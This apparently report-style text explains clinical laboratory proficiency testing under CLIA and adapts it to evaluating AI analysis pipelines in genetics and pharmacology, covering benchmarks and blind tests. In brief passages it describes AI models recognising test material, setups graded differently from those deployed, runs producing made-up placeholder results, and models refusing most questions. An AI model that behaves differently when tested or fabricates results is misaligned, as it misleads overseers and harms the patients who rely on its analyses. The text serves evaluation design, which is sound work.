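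The rule for outliers does not work in groups of ten or fewer results. Programs remove results more than three standard deviations from the original mean, but an extreme result also increases the standard deviation. Among n results, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.85 for ten results. Suppose nine laboratories report a glucose of 100 mg/dL and the tenth reports 200. The mean is 110 and the standard deviation is 31.6, so the program keeps the wrong result. The nine correct results are then 9% below the mean, outside the 8% limit for glucose. The requirement for 80% agreement should stop the program from grading this sample. A median would avoid the problem because it is 100 with or without the tenth result.

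### Acceptance limits in the 2022 rule

A result passes if it is close enough to the assigned value. The table shows three of the current limits, from eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, applied to typical values.

| Test | Limit | Assigned value | Acceptable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | ±8% or ±6 mg/dL, whichever is greater | 90 mg/dL | 82.8 to 97.2 mg/dL |
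| Glucose | Same | 50 mg/dL | 44 to 56 mg/dL |
| Potassium | ±0.3 mmol/L | 4.0 mmol/L | 3.7 to 4.3 mmol/L |
| Hemoglobin | ±4% | 14.0 g/dL | 13.44 to 14.56 g/dL |

Glucose has two limits because a percentage limit becomes very strict at low concentrations. At 50 mg/dL, an 8% limit would allow an error of only 4 mg/dL, which may be stricter than the method can meet or the patient needs.

Clinical trials showing how much error harms patients would be the ideal basis for such limits, but CMS considered this approach infeasible. It relied on biological variability, the natural variation in a substance within one person and between people. If a person's level barely changes from day to day, doctors need an accurate test to notice a real change. CMS also tested possible limits on past PT results, looking for limits that laboratories would fail to meet on about 1% to 2% of samples.

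These two aims sometimes conflicted. Of 53 proposed percentage limits for which biological data existed, 34 were at least as tight as limits based on those data. The other 19 were looser because current methods could not have met tighter limits, so a laboratory can pass PT for those tests without being as accurate as doctors would like. CMS also states that the limits are only for grading PT and that laboratories should not use them as acceptance criteria when validating a method.

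The previous limit for glucose was 10%. If a laboratory's results were on average 5% too high, with a standard deviation of 3%, about 5% of them would fall outside the old limit and the laboratory would fail 2% of rounds. Under the new limit, 16% of its results would fall outside and it would fail 18% of rounds.

### Z-scores in other schemes

Many PT schemes outside CLIA report a z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

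Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value, and σ is a standard deviation that the scheme uses as its unit. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning. If the assigned value is 100 mg/dL and σ is 4, a result of 109 has a z-score of 2.25, which is a warning.

Z-scores help track a laboratory over time. Scores of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.7 in three rounds are all satisfactory, but together they suggest that the laboratory reads too high. An unbiased laboratory with a standard deviation of σ would have an average score near zero over three rounds, with a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.58. This laboratory's average of 1.53 is 2.7 standard errors above zero.

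The z-score's weakness is that it depends on the choice of σ. Some schemes calculate σ from the spread of participants' results, so a laboratory's grade depends on how well the others did. The same result of 109 scores 4.5 if σ is 2 and only 1.5 if σ is 6. CMS prefers fixed limits partly for this reason. They stay the same from round to round, do not penalize laboratories whose peers use very precise instruments, and give laboratories less reason to look for a lenient program. A scheme can keep the z-score and avoid most of these problems by fixing σ in advance according to the accuracy users need.

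### Unsatisfactory rounds and unsuccessful participation

In chemistry and hematology, the pass mark is 80% both for each substance and for the round as a whole, according to the eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests of Moderate Complexity*. Some blood transfusion tests, including the test of whether a donor's blood is compatible with the patient's, have a pass mark of 100%.

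A score below the pass mark makes the round "unsatisfactory". The laboratory has to find and correct the cause, and keep a record of this work for two years. If its results for the same substance are unsatisfactory in two consecutive rounds, or in two out of three, its participation becomes "unsuccessful" and CMS can impose sanctions.

For a first unsuccessful performance, CMS may require only staff training or technical help, unless the laboratory puts patients in immediate danger, has a poor record, or cannot show that it has taken steps to correct the problem. In those cases, CMS can fine the laboratory, place it under state monitoring, stop its Medicare payments, or suspend, limit or revoke its certificate. Before annual adjustments, fines run from $50 to $3,000 per day or violation, and up to $10,000 if patients are in immediate danger.

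### What four out of five can detect

Suppose a laboratory has the same probability p of getting each sample right, and all its results are independent. It passes a round if it gets all five samples right, which has probability p⁵, or exactly four. There are five ways to miss just one sample, each with probability p⁴(1 − p), so

P(pass) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

Let f be the probability of failing a round, 1 − P(pass). The laboratory can fail exactly two of a year's three rounds in three ways, or it can fail all three:

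P(two or more failures in a year) = 3f²(1 − f) + f³

For p = 0.8, the probability of passing a round is 0.328 + 0.410, or 0.74, and the probability of two or more failures in a year is 0.17. The last column of the table gives the probability that, over six rounds, at least two failures occur within three consecutive rounds.

| Share of samples the laboratory gets right | Chance of passing a round | Chance of two or more failures in a year | Chance of unsuccessful participation within two years |
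|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 92% | 2% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 17% | 37% |
| 70% | 53% | 46% | 76% |
| 50% | 19% | 91% | 99% |

A laboratory that gets one glucose result in five wrong is a serious concern, yet it has a better than even chance of avoiding sanctions for two years. A perfect record isn't strong evidence of accuracy either. By the formula used earlier for error-free validation runs, 15 correct results in a year rule out only error rates of about 18% or more, with 95% confidence.

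The leniency does prevent false alarms. If a good laboratory misses 2% of samples, in line with CMS's aim, its chance of failing twice in a year is about 1 in 23,000 for each substance. If 36,000 laboratories are each tested on 20 substances, about 30 of these double failures would occur by chance each year. A much stricter pass mark on so few samples would produce many more.

Real errors are often not independent. A badly calibrated instrument may give wrong results for all five samples in one round and none in the next. If this happens in one round out of five, the laboratory is again right on 80% of samples overall, but its chance of two failures in a year falls from 17% to 10%. A consistent fault can be even harder to detect. If a laboratory always misses low concentrations and each round contains one low sample, it will score 80% and pass every round. The brochure therefore advises laboratories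 to investigate any missed sample, even after a pass.

### The duty to treat test samples like patients' samples

All these calculations assume that the laboratory tests PT samples the way it tests patients' specimens. CLIA requires this and also bans laboratories from comparing results before the reporting deadline, even with other sites of the same organization.

Laboratories may not send PT samples to another laboratory, even when they would normally send such samples on. For example, a laboratory that sends every positive HIV screening test elsewhere for confirmation must stop after the screening test when the sample comes from a PT program. A laboratory that receives another laboratory's PT sample must report it to CMS or another inspecting body and, according to the brochure, should not test it.

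The penalties depend on what the laboratory did with the sample:

- If it reported another laboratory's result as its own, or has intentionally referred samples and it is a repeat offence, CMS revokes its certificate for at least a year. Its owner and operator may not own or run any CLIA laboratory for at least a year.
- If it obtained the other laboratory's result before the round closed but did not report it, CMS suspends or limits the certificate for less than a year, imposes a fine and requires staff training.
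- If no result came back before the round closed, CMS imposes a fine and requires training.

CMS applies a milder rule to a first referral that followed the laboratory's normal written procedure for confirmatory tests, treating it as improper but not intentional.

Cheating can therefore bring a laboratory much heavier penalties than failing. This makes sense because submitting another laboratory's answer hides a problem that an honest failure would have revealed, leaving it unfixed and giving patients' doctors false reassurance.

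An AI pipeline might similarly send a test table to a stronger model. If it also does this with real tables, the stronger model is part of the pipeline and should be included in the test. CLIA's rule can be stricter because the second laboratory takes part in PT under its own certificate, whereas an outside model may have no such test. A suitable rule for AI would allow every tool the pipeline normally uses and require a log of all outside calls, so the organizer can compare them with calls during ordinary work.

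### Theranos and the choice of machine

A laboratory can also keep the samples in-house but test them on the wrong machine. Theranos, a US company, became famous for promising to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood using its own device. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2015 that Theranos staff had divided some PT samples between this device and conventional machines, and got different results for several tests. Former employees said management then told them to report only the results from the conventional machines. Theranos denied breaking the rules.

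This kind of substitution can be legal under CLIA, because PT is compulsory only for the method that a laboratory mainly uses for patients at the time of the round. Running the PT samples on a conventional machine was correct if that machine handled most patients' samples for the given test. If most went to the company's device instead, the grade applied to a machine that had not produced those patients' results. In either case, a good grade would have been no evidence that the device worked.

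The AI counterpart is to grade one version or setup of a pipeline and deploy another. This can easily happen without intent to deceive. A developer might enter the newest model with a generous time limit, while daily work runs on a cheaper model with a shorter one. Or the provider might replace the model a week after the round. The product name may not change in either case, so the entry should record the exact model version, prompts, tools, settings and data access. The organizer can also send the test tables through the same interface users rely on and check the logs afterwards.

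CLIA's focus on the main method would leave part of some AI pipelines untested. These pipelines send easy tables to a small model and difficult ones to a large model. If the small model handles 80% of the work, it would count as the main method, and nobody would test the large model on the difficult tables, where mistakes are most likely. It would be better to test the whole pipeline, including the step that assigns tables to models, and report each model's results separately.

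### Commutability and peer-group grading

Even when a laboratory tests a PT sample honestly and on the right machine, the result can be misleading if the sample is not commutable, meaning that it does not behave like a patient's specimen. Freeze-dried material can have this problem. *Performance in Proficiency Testing* (Rej, 1995) reports an experiment in which the New York State program sent laboratories three kinds of sample in one round: ordinary liquid serum, liquid serum made from plasma, and freeze-dried serum made from plasma. The table gives the spread of results between laboratories, as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

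| Substance | Ordinary liquid serum | Freeze-dried serum |
|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 11.4% | 52.1% |
| Creatinine | 10.4% | 44.9% |
| Calcium | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Glucose | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Sodium | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The freeze-dried material was commutable enough for glucose and sodium, but for HDL cholesterol it made laboratories look far less consistent than they were with ordinary serum. Results for the enzyme creatine kinase formed one cluster in liquid serum and two in the freeze-dried material. Errors in dissolving the powder could not have been the main cause of these differences, because they would have affected glucose and sodium too.

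Programs use peer groups to avoid blaming laboratories for such effects. Suppose methods A and B agree on patients' glucose, but on a freeze-dried sample A reads 100 mg/dL and B reads 120. If equal numbers of laboratories use each method, the overall average is 110, and with a limit of 8% everyone fails. If the program instead grades each laboratory against the average for its method, everyone correctly passes.

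Now suppose that B also reads 20% too high on patient samples. The PT results are the same and every laboratory still passes, but half the laboratories are now giving patients wrong results. To tell the two situations apart, the program needs a commutable sample with a value assigned by a reference method. Rej warned that peer-group grading may keep poor methods in use, and CMS acknowledges that it makes the acceptance limits more tolerant in practice.

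A laboratory scientist can check commutability by measuring patients' specimens and the PT material with two methods. If the methods agree on the specimens but disagree on the PT material, the material is not commutable for those methods. A tester could check simulated tables the same way, by running two AI pipelines on 30 real tables and on the simulated ones. If the pipelines nearly always agree on the real tables but often disagree on the simulated ones, or the reverse, the simulation differs from real data in some way that matters.

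Organizers have much less reason to use peer groups when grading AI pipelines. If one model cannot read an oddly formatted test table, they can correct the table and send it again, which is far cheaper than preparing a new batch of serum. Grading each pipeline against others built on the same model would hide the mistakes that come from that model.

### Whether PT scores reflect results on patients

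The most direct evidence comes from comparing PT scores with the accuracy of results already reported for patients. While inspecting more than 200 laboratories, New York inspectors collected portions of two patients' specimens from each and had a state laboratory remeasure them by a reference method. For theophylline, an asthma drug that is dangerous at high doses, every laboratory that PT identified as substandard was also unreliable on patients' specimens. Of the laboratories that PT did not identify as substandard, 94% were reliable. Laboratories that read too high or too low in PT also tended to do so on patients' specimens.

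Cholesterol results averaged about 1.5% too high in both patients' specimens and proficiency testing. In patients' specimens, 88% of results were within 10% of the reference value, compared with about 85% in proficiency testing. Yet 20 patients' specimens, about 7%, had errors that put the patient in the wrong category of heart risk.

These results are encouraging, but both substances are stable and have good reference methods, so they are among the easier ones to test. Rej worked for the state health department that ran the program. He also points out that PT covers only part of the work. A patient's result can be wrong because someone drew the blood at the wrong time, mislabelled the tube or left it in the heat, and none of this can happen to a sample that arrives from a PT program. The equivalent errors for an AI pipeline occur before it receives the table, for example when a clinic enters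 the wrong dose.

It is harder to show that taking part in PT makes laboratories better. Scores do rise. When New York introduced PT for LH, a hormone involved in fertility, the average score rose from 80.1% in the first round to 91.4% in the second, four months later, and the number of failing laboratories fell from 19 to 6. But some laboratories had stopped offering the test, which can raise the average even if no laboratory improves. For example, if 80 laboratories score 95% and 20 score 60%, the average is 88%. If the 20 leave, it becomes 95%.

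Their departure still helps patients if better laboratories take over the work. It may not help if the weak laboratories switch to waived tests, which do not require PT. Westgard (2008) raises this possibility in *The Quality of Proficiency Testing*. Laboratories may also simply become better at handling PT samples. Westgard quotes Peterson and colleagues' conclusion that no single study "unequivocally demonstrates" that PT reduces errors on patients' samples.

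Some indirect evidence points to real improvement. After CLIA extended compulsory PT to more laboratories, scores improved most among those that had not previously had to take part, and CMS reports that failure rates are now roughly the same for all types of laboratory. Laboratories getting practice at PT, and others dropping out, could also explain part of this. In a College of American Pathologists study, which Westgard also cites, half of the investigations into repeated PT failures found and corrected a technical problem, such as a faulty instrument or method. Such repairs should also benefit patients. PT probably improves laboratories that act on their failures, but nobody has measured by how much.

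The share of laboratories with PT failures can also rise in one group while falling overall. Among all US laboratories, the share with at least one failure fell from about 12% in 1998 to 7% in 2003. But among those inspected by the College of American Pathologists, mostly hospital laboratories, it rose from 4.1% in 1999 to 6.8% in 2003.

### A round for AI pipelines

An organizer of proficiency testing for AI pipelines should not build or sell any of them, or depend on those who do. CLIA limits organizers to nonprofit and public bodies, which is a reasonable starting point. The participants should be the organizations that use the pipelines, such as a drug company or a hospital, because their prompts, tools and data access affect the answers. A model provider could enter its own setup, but its grade would not apply to a customer's setup.

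Five tables per round would be too few. Tables are easy to copy and send, so a round for the example pipeline could contain 59 different ones and require every AUC to be within 5%. A pipeline that gets 90% of tables right would pass a five-sample CLIA round 92% of the time, but the 59-table round only 0.2% of the time. A very good pipeline would still usually pass the larger round.

The tables should also include distractions. In bacteriology, at least a quarter of proficiency testing samples must mix the organism of interest with the harmless bacteria normally found alongside it. An AI round could put outdated copies or another drug's data in a quarter of the folders.

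CLIA's scoring for bacteriology would suit pipelines that return lists, such as genes or mutations. The score is the number of organisms a laboratory identifies correctly, divided by the number present plus the number it reports wrongly. If a sample contains one organism and the laboratory reports that organism and one that is absent, it scores 50%. This is the Jaccard index, which Fa and colleagues used for lists of genes, and it prevents a pipeline from scoring well by listing everything.

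The assigned value for a simulated table comes from the simulation. For real tables that require judgement, the organizer could appoint referees, such as ten experts who each calculate the AUC with conventional software. If fewer than eight agree within a set limit, the organizer should leave the table out of the score, because awarding everyone 100%, as CLIA programs do when too few referees agree, would make pipelines look better than they are.

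The average of the participants' answers would be a poor assigned value if many pipelines used the same model. Suppose 20 pipelines take part, and 18 share a model that omits the tail of the example curve. Those 18 return 18.8 mg·h/L, and the other two return the correct 20.0. The average is 18.92. A 5% limit around it accepts results from 17.97 to 19.87, so only the two correct pipelines fail. Agreement is 90%, above the 80% that CLIA requires, and the outlier rule removes no results.

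More participants would not necessarily help. If n participants have errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of the average error is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With σ = 5% and independent errors, averaging the results of 20 participants reduces the standard error to 1.1%. With ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 3.6%, and adding more participants cannot bring it below 3.5%. The errors of AI models are often correlated, even when the models come from different developers.

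Comparing similar pipelines still helps to find the cause of a mistake. If ten pipelines share a model and only one omits the tail, its prompts or tools are probably at fault. If all ten omit it, the model is the likely cause, and the organizer can warn all of the model's users, including those who did not take part.

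## Proficiency tests sent as data files

Most proficiency testing (PT) programs send physical samples. Since 2016, the College of American Pathologists has also sent laboratories data files, which test only the software that looks for mutations in a tumour's DNA. These tests are the closest existing model for checking an AI pipeline, because participants receive data and return an analysis. Recent benchmarks give AI agents similar tasks, but they measure the performance of AI models rather than of the organizations that use them, and a low score has no formal consequences.

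### How the College edits sequence files

A sequencing machine reads DNA in short fragments, and hundreds or thousands of these "reads" may cover each position in a gene. The laboratory's software works out where each read belongs in the genome, looks for differences from a reference sequence, discards those that look like machine errors, and names the rest. A tumour sample usually contains healthy cells too, so a mutation may appear in only some of the reads. The share of reads at that position that carry the mutation is its variant allele fraction, so a mutation found in 100 of 1,000 reads has a fraction of 10%.

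The College makes a test by editing the reads in real files from a well-studied specimen, a method known as in silico proficiency testing. If 1,000 reads cover a position, changing the letter there in 100 of them creates a mutation with a fraction of 10%. The files keep the errors and uneven coverage of real sequencing, but the College knows which mutations it added. Laboratories download the files and run them through the software they use for patients.

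In a pilot, the College added 26 mutations at fractions of 10% to 50%. Laboratories found an average of 24.6 (95%) and reported no false positives. They found an average of 21.4 of the 22 mutations with fractions above 15%, which implies that they found about 3.2 of the other four (80%).

The regular surveys were harder. *Four-Year Laboratory Performance of the First College of American Pathologists In Silico* (2023) covers 78 laboratories from 2016 to 2019. Users of Illumina's sequencing system found 1,901 of 2,112 mutations (90.0%), and users of Thermo Fisher's found 2,153 of 2,272 (94.8%). False alarms were rare, with 9,303 of 9,320 negative results correct (99.8%). Most of the missed mutations changed several neighbouring letters or had fractions below 25%.

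### Why laboratories gave wrong answers

Some of the "missed" mutations were naming errors. *Next-Generation Sequencing Somatic and Germline Assay Troubleshooting Guide Derived From Proficiency Testing* (Nardi, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2022) examines recurring mistakes in the College's surveys, both file-only and those with physical samples. When two neighbouring DNA letters change, a laboratory should report one combined mutation. Some reported two separate mutations, or left one out because it looked harmless by itself. In the solid tumour surveys, 12% to 38% of laboratories got such pairs wrong, depending on the mutation.

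In the 2018 file-only survey, 8 of 31 laboratories did not correctly report a 12-letter duplication in the cancer gene ERBB2. Most of the eight had probably detected it but called it an insertion or gave the wrong position. When a duplication could fit at several positions, the naming convention uses the last one, but most software uses the first.

An AI pipeline can make the same kind of mistake by calculating an AUC correctly and reporting it in the wrong units. The organizer should specify the units and format, and count reporting errors separately from calculation errors because they need different fixes.

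Other wrong answers came from the reference data. In a survey of inherited mutations, 48 of 93 laboratories reported a mutation at one position in the gene PRSS1, 44 reported none, and one could not tell. The genome contains near-copies of this gene. The software misidentified them as PRSS1 and reported a mutation when it used one version of the reference genome, but reported none with another version. One laboratory checked with a different sequencing method and found no mutation, so the narrow majority was probably wrong. An organizer who adds the mutations to the data knows where they are without relying on the majority result.

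### Six laboratories exchange their files

The College's files suit only laboratories that use one of two common kits. *Multi-Institutional FASTQ File Exchange as a Means of Proficiency Testing for Next-Generation* (Davies, Farooqi and colleagues, 2016) describes an alternative in which laboratories pool files they already have. Six laboratories that used the same kit, covering 26 cancer genes, each contributed the raw data from four samples. Of the 24 samples, 21 came from patients and three were commercial reference materials. Five of the laboratories then analysed all 24 as if they were clinical cases, but the sixth could not analyse files from elsewhere.

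All five laboratories found all nine clinically important single-letter mutations. They did much worse on seven important insertions and deletions, each more than ten letters long. Two laboratories found all seven, but only two of the seven were reported by every laboratory that accepted the sample.

Three of the five laboratories missed a 15-letter duplication in the gene EGFR. One found it after changing a filter. At another, the software had apparently discarded most of the reads that contained the duplication. The third never found an explanation. Several laboratories adjusted or updated their software after the exchange and then found mutations they had missed. But success on the same file does not show that the software will find similar mutations in other files. Davies and colleagues also warn that looser filters may produce more false alarms.

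When laboratories found a mutation, they usually agreed on its fraction. For 54 of 66 mutations, the highest and lowest reported values differed by no more than five percentage points. Most errors were about whether a mutation was present rather than about its fraction, and errors of this kind make averages misleading for AI pipelines too.

The exchange had no complete answer key. Davies and colleagues compiled the list of mutations from the laboratories' own reports, so a mutation that all five missed would not have counted against any of them. Edited files avoid this problem but are less realistic than files from real tumours, so an organizer could use some of each.

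### What a file-only test misses

A file-only test begins after a laboratory would have prepared and sequenced the DNA, so it cannot detect errors in those steps. In the College's blood cancer surveys, laboratories do this work themselves, and three of the surveys included the same mutation in the gene CEBPA. On average, 28% of laboratories using one preparation method got it wrong, compared with under 1% of those using another. This difference would not have appeared if every laboratory had received the same reads. A file-only test also cannot detect that a laboratory has swapped two patients' tubes.

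A test sent as data files may also leave out part of the analysis. The laboratories in the exchange had other procedures for finding insertions and deletions, including software that could not read the exchanged files. Davies and colleagues found no patient who had been harmed by a missed mutation, so the exchange made the laboratories look worse than they were in practice. If an AI pipeline normally fetches tables from a hospital database, the tester should place the test tables in that database, because uploading them by hand would leave the retrieval step untested.

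The College offers its file-only surveys as a supplement to physical samples. Enrolment fell from 63 laboratories in 2016 to 52 in 2019, while enrolment in the solid tumour survey grew from 140 to 265. Nardi and colleagues do not explain the difference, but physical samples have the advantage of testing the sequencing and the software together.

### GeneBench-Pro

On 30 June 2026, OpenAI published GeneBench-Pro, a set of 129 problems in genetics and medicine. Each problem gives an AI agent a folder of messy data and a short question. The agent chooses the analysis and returns one or more numbers.

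One problem concerns a disease that a child can inherit only if both parents carry a faulty copy of a gene. The agent must estimate the probability that a person of African ancestry is a carrier despite a negative test, and then the risk to a child conceived with a partner drawn at random from a list. If both parents are carriers, the child has a one in four chance of being affected, so the risk is

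person's carrier probability × partner's carrier probability × 1/4

The correct carrier probability after a negative test is 0.0396 and the correct risk is 0.00277, which implies a partner's carrier probability of 0.28. An agent will get the wrong answer if it averages only the partners who took the test instead of everyone on the list, or if it overlooks that the test detects one mutation less reliably in people of African ancestry.

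Li and Ho (2026) say they simulated all the data in *GeneBench-Pro* because competent analysts of real data often make different but defensible choices. They designed each problem so that reasonable choices give the same graded result, then made plausible mistakes on purpose to check that the resulting answers clearly fail. They also ran AI models on draft problems and checked the logs for shortcuts.

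Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems and found errors in some of the answers. In one problem, the reference solution used the wrong kind of regression. In another, an incorrect formula made the genetic scores of simulated parents and children too weakly correlated. OpenAI corrected or redesigned the faulty problems and withdrew two. The other 47 problems in the final set had no outside review, so a few may still have wrong answers.

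An attempt passes only if every number is within a limit fixed in advance. Most models made ten attempts at each problem. The June scores below are from Li and Ho, and the September scores are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Pass rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | June 2026 |
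| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.1% | September 2026 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by 3.6 points between the two publications, so the fairest measure of GPT-6 Astra's improvement is the 4.8-point difference between the two models' September scores. OpenAI has since released a newer model, which it describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Failures were concentrated in particular problems. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at 46% of the problems and passed at least half of its attempts at 30%. Models often detected a fault in the data but did not change the analysis enough, like the agent in BioAgent Bench that detected corrupted files and carried on. In one problem, six measurements were supposed to reflect the amount of one protein, but two were unreliable. GPT-5.5 corrected other faults and then averaged all six, while GPT-5.6 Sol left out the two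 unreliable ones.

Reviewers estimated that a human expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical problem, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026). The published scores cover only AI models, so they do not show how often an expert would pass.

### BixBench3

Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) tests AI agents on real data from 20 published biology studies. For each study, an agent receives the raw data (67 gigabytes on average), a research objective, and a general plan of the methods. It must produce between four and 14 outputs, such as a table of genes that are more active in diseased tissue. A program compares these outputs, 138 across all the studies, with the published versions, and the score for a study is the share that match closely enough.

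On 26 August 2026, Koch reported average scores for 13 models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest, at 0.48, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest, at 0.00. Outputs that came directly from the raw data averaged 0.30 across models, compared with 0.24 for those that needed three or more stages of analysis. Low-scoring runs often stopped early or repeated the same failed step. They were also more likely to contain made-up or placeholder results, which a reader might mistake for real ones.

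Newer models have done slightly better. The leaderboard in Edison Advances' *BixBench3* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Argon at 0.523 (16 October), Claude Fable 5.1 with a fallback at 0.515 (21 September), Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.502 (30 September) and GPT-6 Astra at 0.492 (21 September). Twenty studies are too few to rank models this close together. If a model's scores vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.25, its average has a standard error of 0.25/√20, or about 0.06, while first and fourth place are only 0.03 apart. Comparing the models study by study would be somewhat more precise, because they all analyse the same studies.

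A published result is a less reliable answer key than a simulation because the study may contain errors, and an agent that avoids those errors will lose points. BixBench3 also has to prescribe the methods, since a valid alternative could give a different output. It therefore tests how well an agent carries out a plan, while GeneBench-Pro also tests whether the agent can choose one.

### Benchmarks compared with a proficiency scheme

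The table compares the two benchmarks with PT under CLIA.

| | CLIA proficiency testing | GeneBench-Pro | BixBench3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test | Each laboratory, with its own staff and equipment | AI models in a standard setup | AI models in a standard setup |
| How often | Usually three rounds a year | When someone tests a new model | When someone tests a new model |
| Are the items new? | New samples each round | Reused; 119 of 129 are unpublished | Reused; all are public |
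| Limits | A limit for each result and usually a pass mark of 80% | A limit for each number, but no pass mark | A required match with each published output, but no pass mark |
| After a failure | The laboratory must correct the cause; repeated failures can bring sanctions | No required action | No required action |

A hospital cannot treat a model's benchmark score as its own, because the hospital's setup will differ from the one tested. OpenAI, for example, ran GeneBench-Pro in an isolated environment with standard scientific software and no internet access.

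A benchmark score is also a poor estimate of the error rate in routine work, because benchmark developers choose problems hard enough to separate the best models. A model with a 37.1% chance of solving each problem would pass a five-sample CLIA round about 7% of the time, but CLIA samples are meant to resemble routine patient specimens. Developers would probably replace a benchmark on which every model scored 99%, though such a score is normal and reassuring in PT. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a newer benchmark on 6 November 2026 that is closer to PT in this respect, because it consists of 100 routine laboratory tasks.

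Proficiency tests and AI evaluations also treat missing answers differently. Under CLIA, a missing report normally scores zero. Li and Ho excluded the few attempts that ended in technical or formatting errors, and OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its September comparison because they refused most of the questions. Excluding refusals makes sense when comparing scientific ability. But a hospital whose pipeline refuses to analyse a table has no result, so a proficiency round should count the refusal as a failure.

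OpenAI makes both GeneBench-Pro and some of the models tested on it. To allow independent testing, it has given 50 of the problems to Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. It published ten others and kept 69 private.

Edison Advances' *BixBench3* is fully public, and its dataset page identifies all 20 source papers, most of them preprints from June 2025 to March 2026. A model trained after a paper appeared may have learned the paper's conclusions, though it is unlikely to have memorized large tables of results.

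The College's surveys sometimes repeat mutations as well. In 2018, 9 of 129 laboratories reported a common sequencing error in the gene ASXL1 as a mutation. When the same sequencing error could occur in the next year's survey, only 2 of 154 laboratories reported it as a mutation. The laboratories may have become better at recognizing such errors in general, or only at this position.

### Making a file-based round

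To make a round for the example pipeline, the organizer should look at the tables that participants analyse in practice. Suppose that one in five lacks a blood sample, one in ten has a late concentration too low to measure, and one in twenty has a time in the wrong column. In a round of 59 tables, about 12 should have the first fault, six the second and three the third. The score will then estimate the error rate in ordinary work. The organizer can add tables with rare but dangerous faults and report those results separately.

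For each table, the organizer simulates a patient with a new dose, clearance and volume, shifts the sampling times by a few minutes, and adds measurement error, which changes the correct answer. Suppose the error raises two readings in the original example, from 1.34 to 1.41 mg/L at four hours and from 0.90 to 0.94 at eight. A correct analysis of the table then gives an AUC of about 20.3 mg·h/L, although the simulated patient's true AUC is 20.0. The organizer should grade against 20.3, as Li and Ho do in similar cases, because with a 1% limit, grading against 20.0 would fail a pipeline that analyzed the table correctly.

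The organizer then adds the faults and deliberately makes the likely mistakes. The next table shows this for the original example without measurement error, after the four-hour sample is removed.

| Analysis | AUC (mg·h/L) | Error | Result with a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the gap and allows for the curvature | 20.0 | 0% | Pass |
| Skips the gap and uses straight lines | 20.8 | +3.8% | Pass |
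| Treats the missing value as zero and uses straight lines | 16.6 | −17% | Fail |
| Skips the gap, uses straight lines and forgets the tail | 18.9 | −5.3% | Fail |

The last analysis fails only narrowly, because the straight lines add area that partly makes up for the missing tail. With slightly different numbers, it might pass. If the organizer moves the final blood sample from 24 hours to 16, more of the AUC lies in the tail, and the same mistake gives 16.3, which is 19% too low.

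Next, at least two experts analyse every table using the same instructions participants will receive. They should not see the simulation or the intended answer until they have finished. OpenAI's reviewers saw the full design, which helps find errors in the code but could also make an intended answer look more convincing than it is. If an expert gets a different result, the organizer has to find out whether the answer, the table or the instructions are wrong. For example, the instructions might not specify whether the AUC should include the tail. If the experts still disagree after a correction, the organizer should not use the table.

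A trial run with an AI pipeline can reveal shortcuts, such as a clearance left in a hidden column. The organizer should run the AI model on its own computers, because an outside provider may keep copies of the files.

All participants then analyse the tables during the same short period. Because simulation takes little computing time, each participant can receive different doses and clearances with the same faults, so copying another participant's answers would not help.

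After the deadline, the organizer publishes the tables and answers and stops using them for grading. Participants can use them to find and correct mistakes, but a later pass on the same tables would be weak evidence of improvement, since a developer may have fixed only those cases. The next round needs new tables and some new kinds of fault. But if all the kinds of fault changed, a lower average score might only mean that the round was harder. The organizer could keep about three quarters of the mix of faults the same and report results for old and new kinds separately.

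## Test samples disguised as routine work

In every proficiency testing (PT) round described so far, participants know which samples or files are tests. CLIA requires laboratories to treat these samples like patients' specimens. Unlike these declared tests, a blind test is disguised as routine work, so it can show whether laboratories comply. Laboratories have made more errors on blind tests than on declared ones. A forensic laboratory in Houston has run blind tests for more than ten years. Disguising a test from an AI pipeline is harder, because AI models can often distinguish test material from real work.

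### The same blood, declared and disguised

In the blood lead study, Parsons and colleagues used up to 72 pools of blood from state laboratories in New York and Wisconsin. They disguised portions as routine patient specimens and sent them to up to 42 certified laboratories, which also received portions of the same pools openly from the PT program. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 µg/dL or 10% of the target, whichever was greater. Results were unacceptable for 17.7% of the disguised samples and 4.5% of the declared ones.

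By the formula used earlier for CLIA rounds, a laboratory that gets 95.5% of samples right passes 98% of five-sample rounds, while one that gets 82.3% right passes 78%. The weaker laboratory has a 12% chance of failing at least two of a year's three rounds, compared with 0.1% for the better one.

Individual laboratories differed widely from these averages. In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on blind and declared samples. Six of the 13 might still have met CLIA's standard on their blind results. The other seven passed the declared samples but scored below 80% on the blind ones, and two of them had discrepancies large enough to justify further investigation.

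Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60% of laboratories make a special effort on declared samples, but that most of the differences are clinically insignificant and unlikely to affect a laboratory's PT record. That may be true of a typical laboratory, but PT exists largely to find the worst ones, and at seven of the 22 laboratories the declared results hid a failing performance. The researchers suggest occasional blind tests, which might discourage laboratories from giving test samples special care.

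Special care may not explain the whole gap. A disguised sample also goes through the laboratory's ordinary reception, where staff can mislabel it or enter it under the wrong name. These errors affect patients too, so a blind test should include them.

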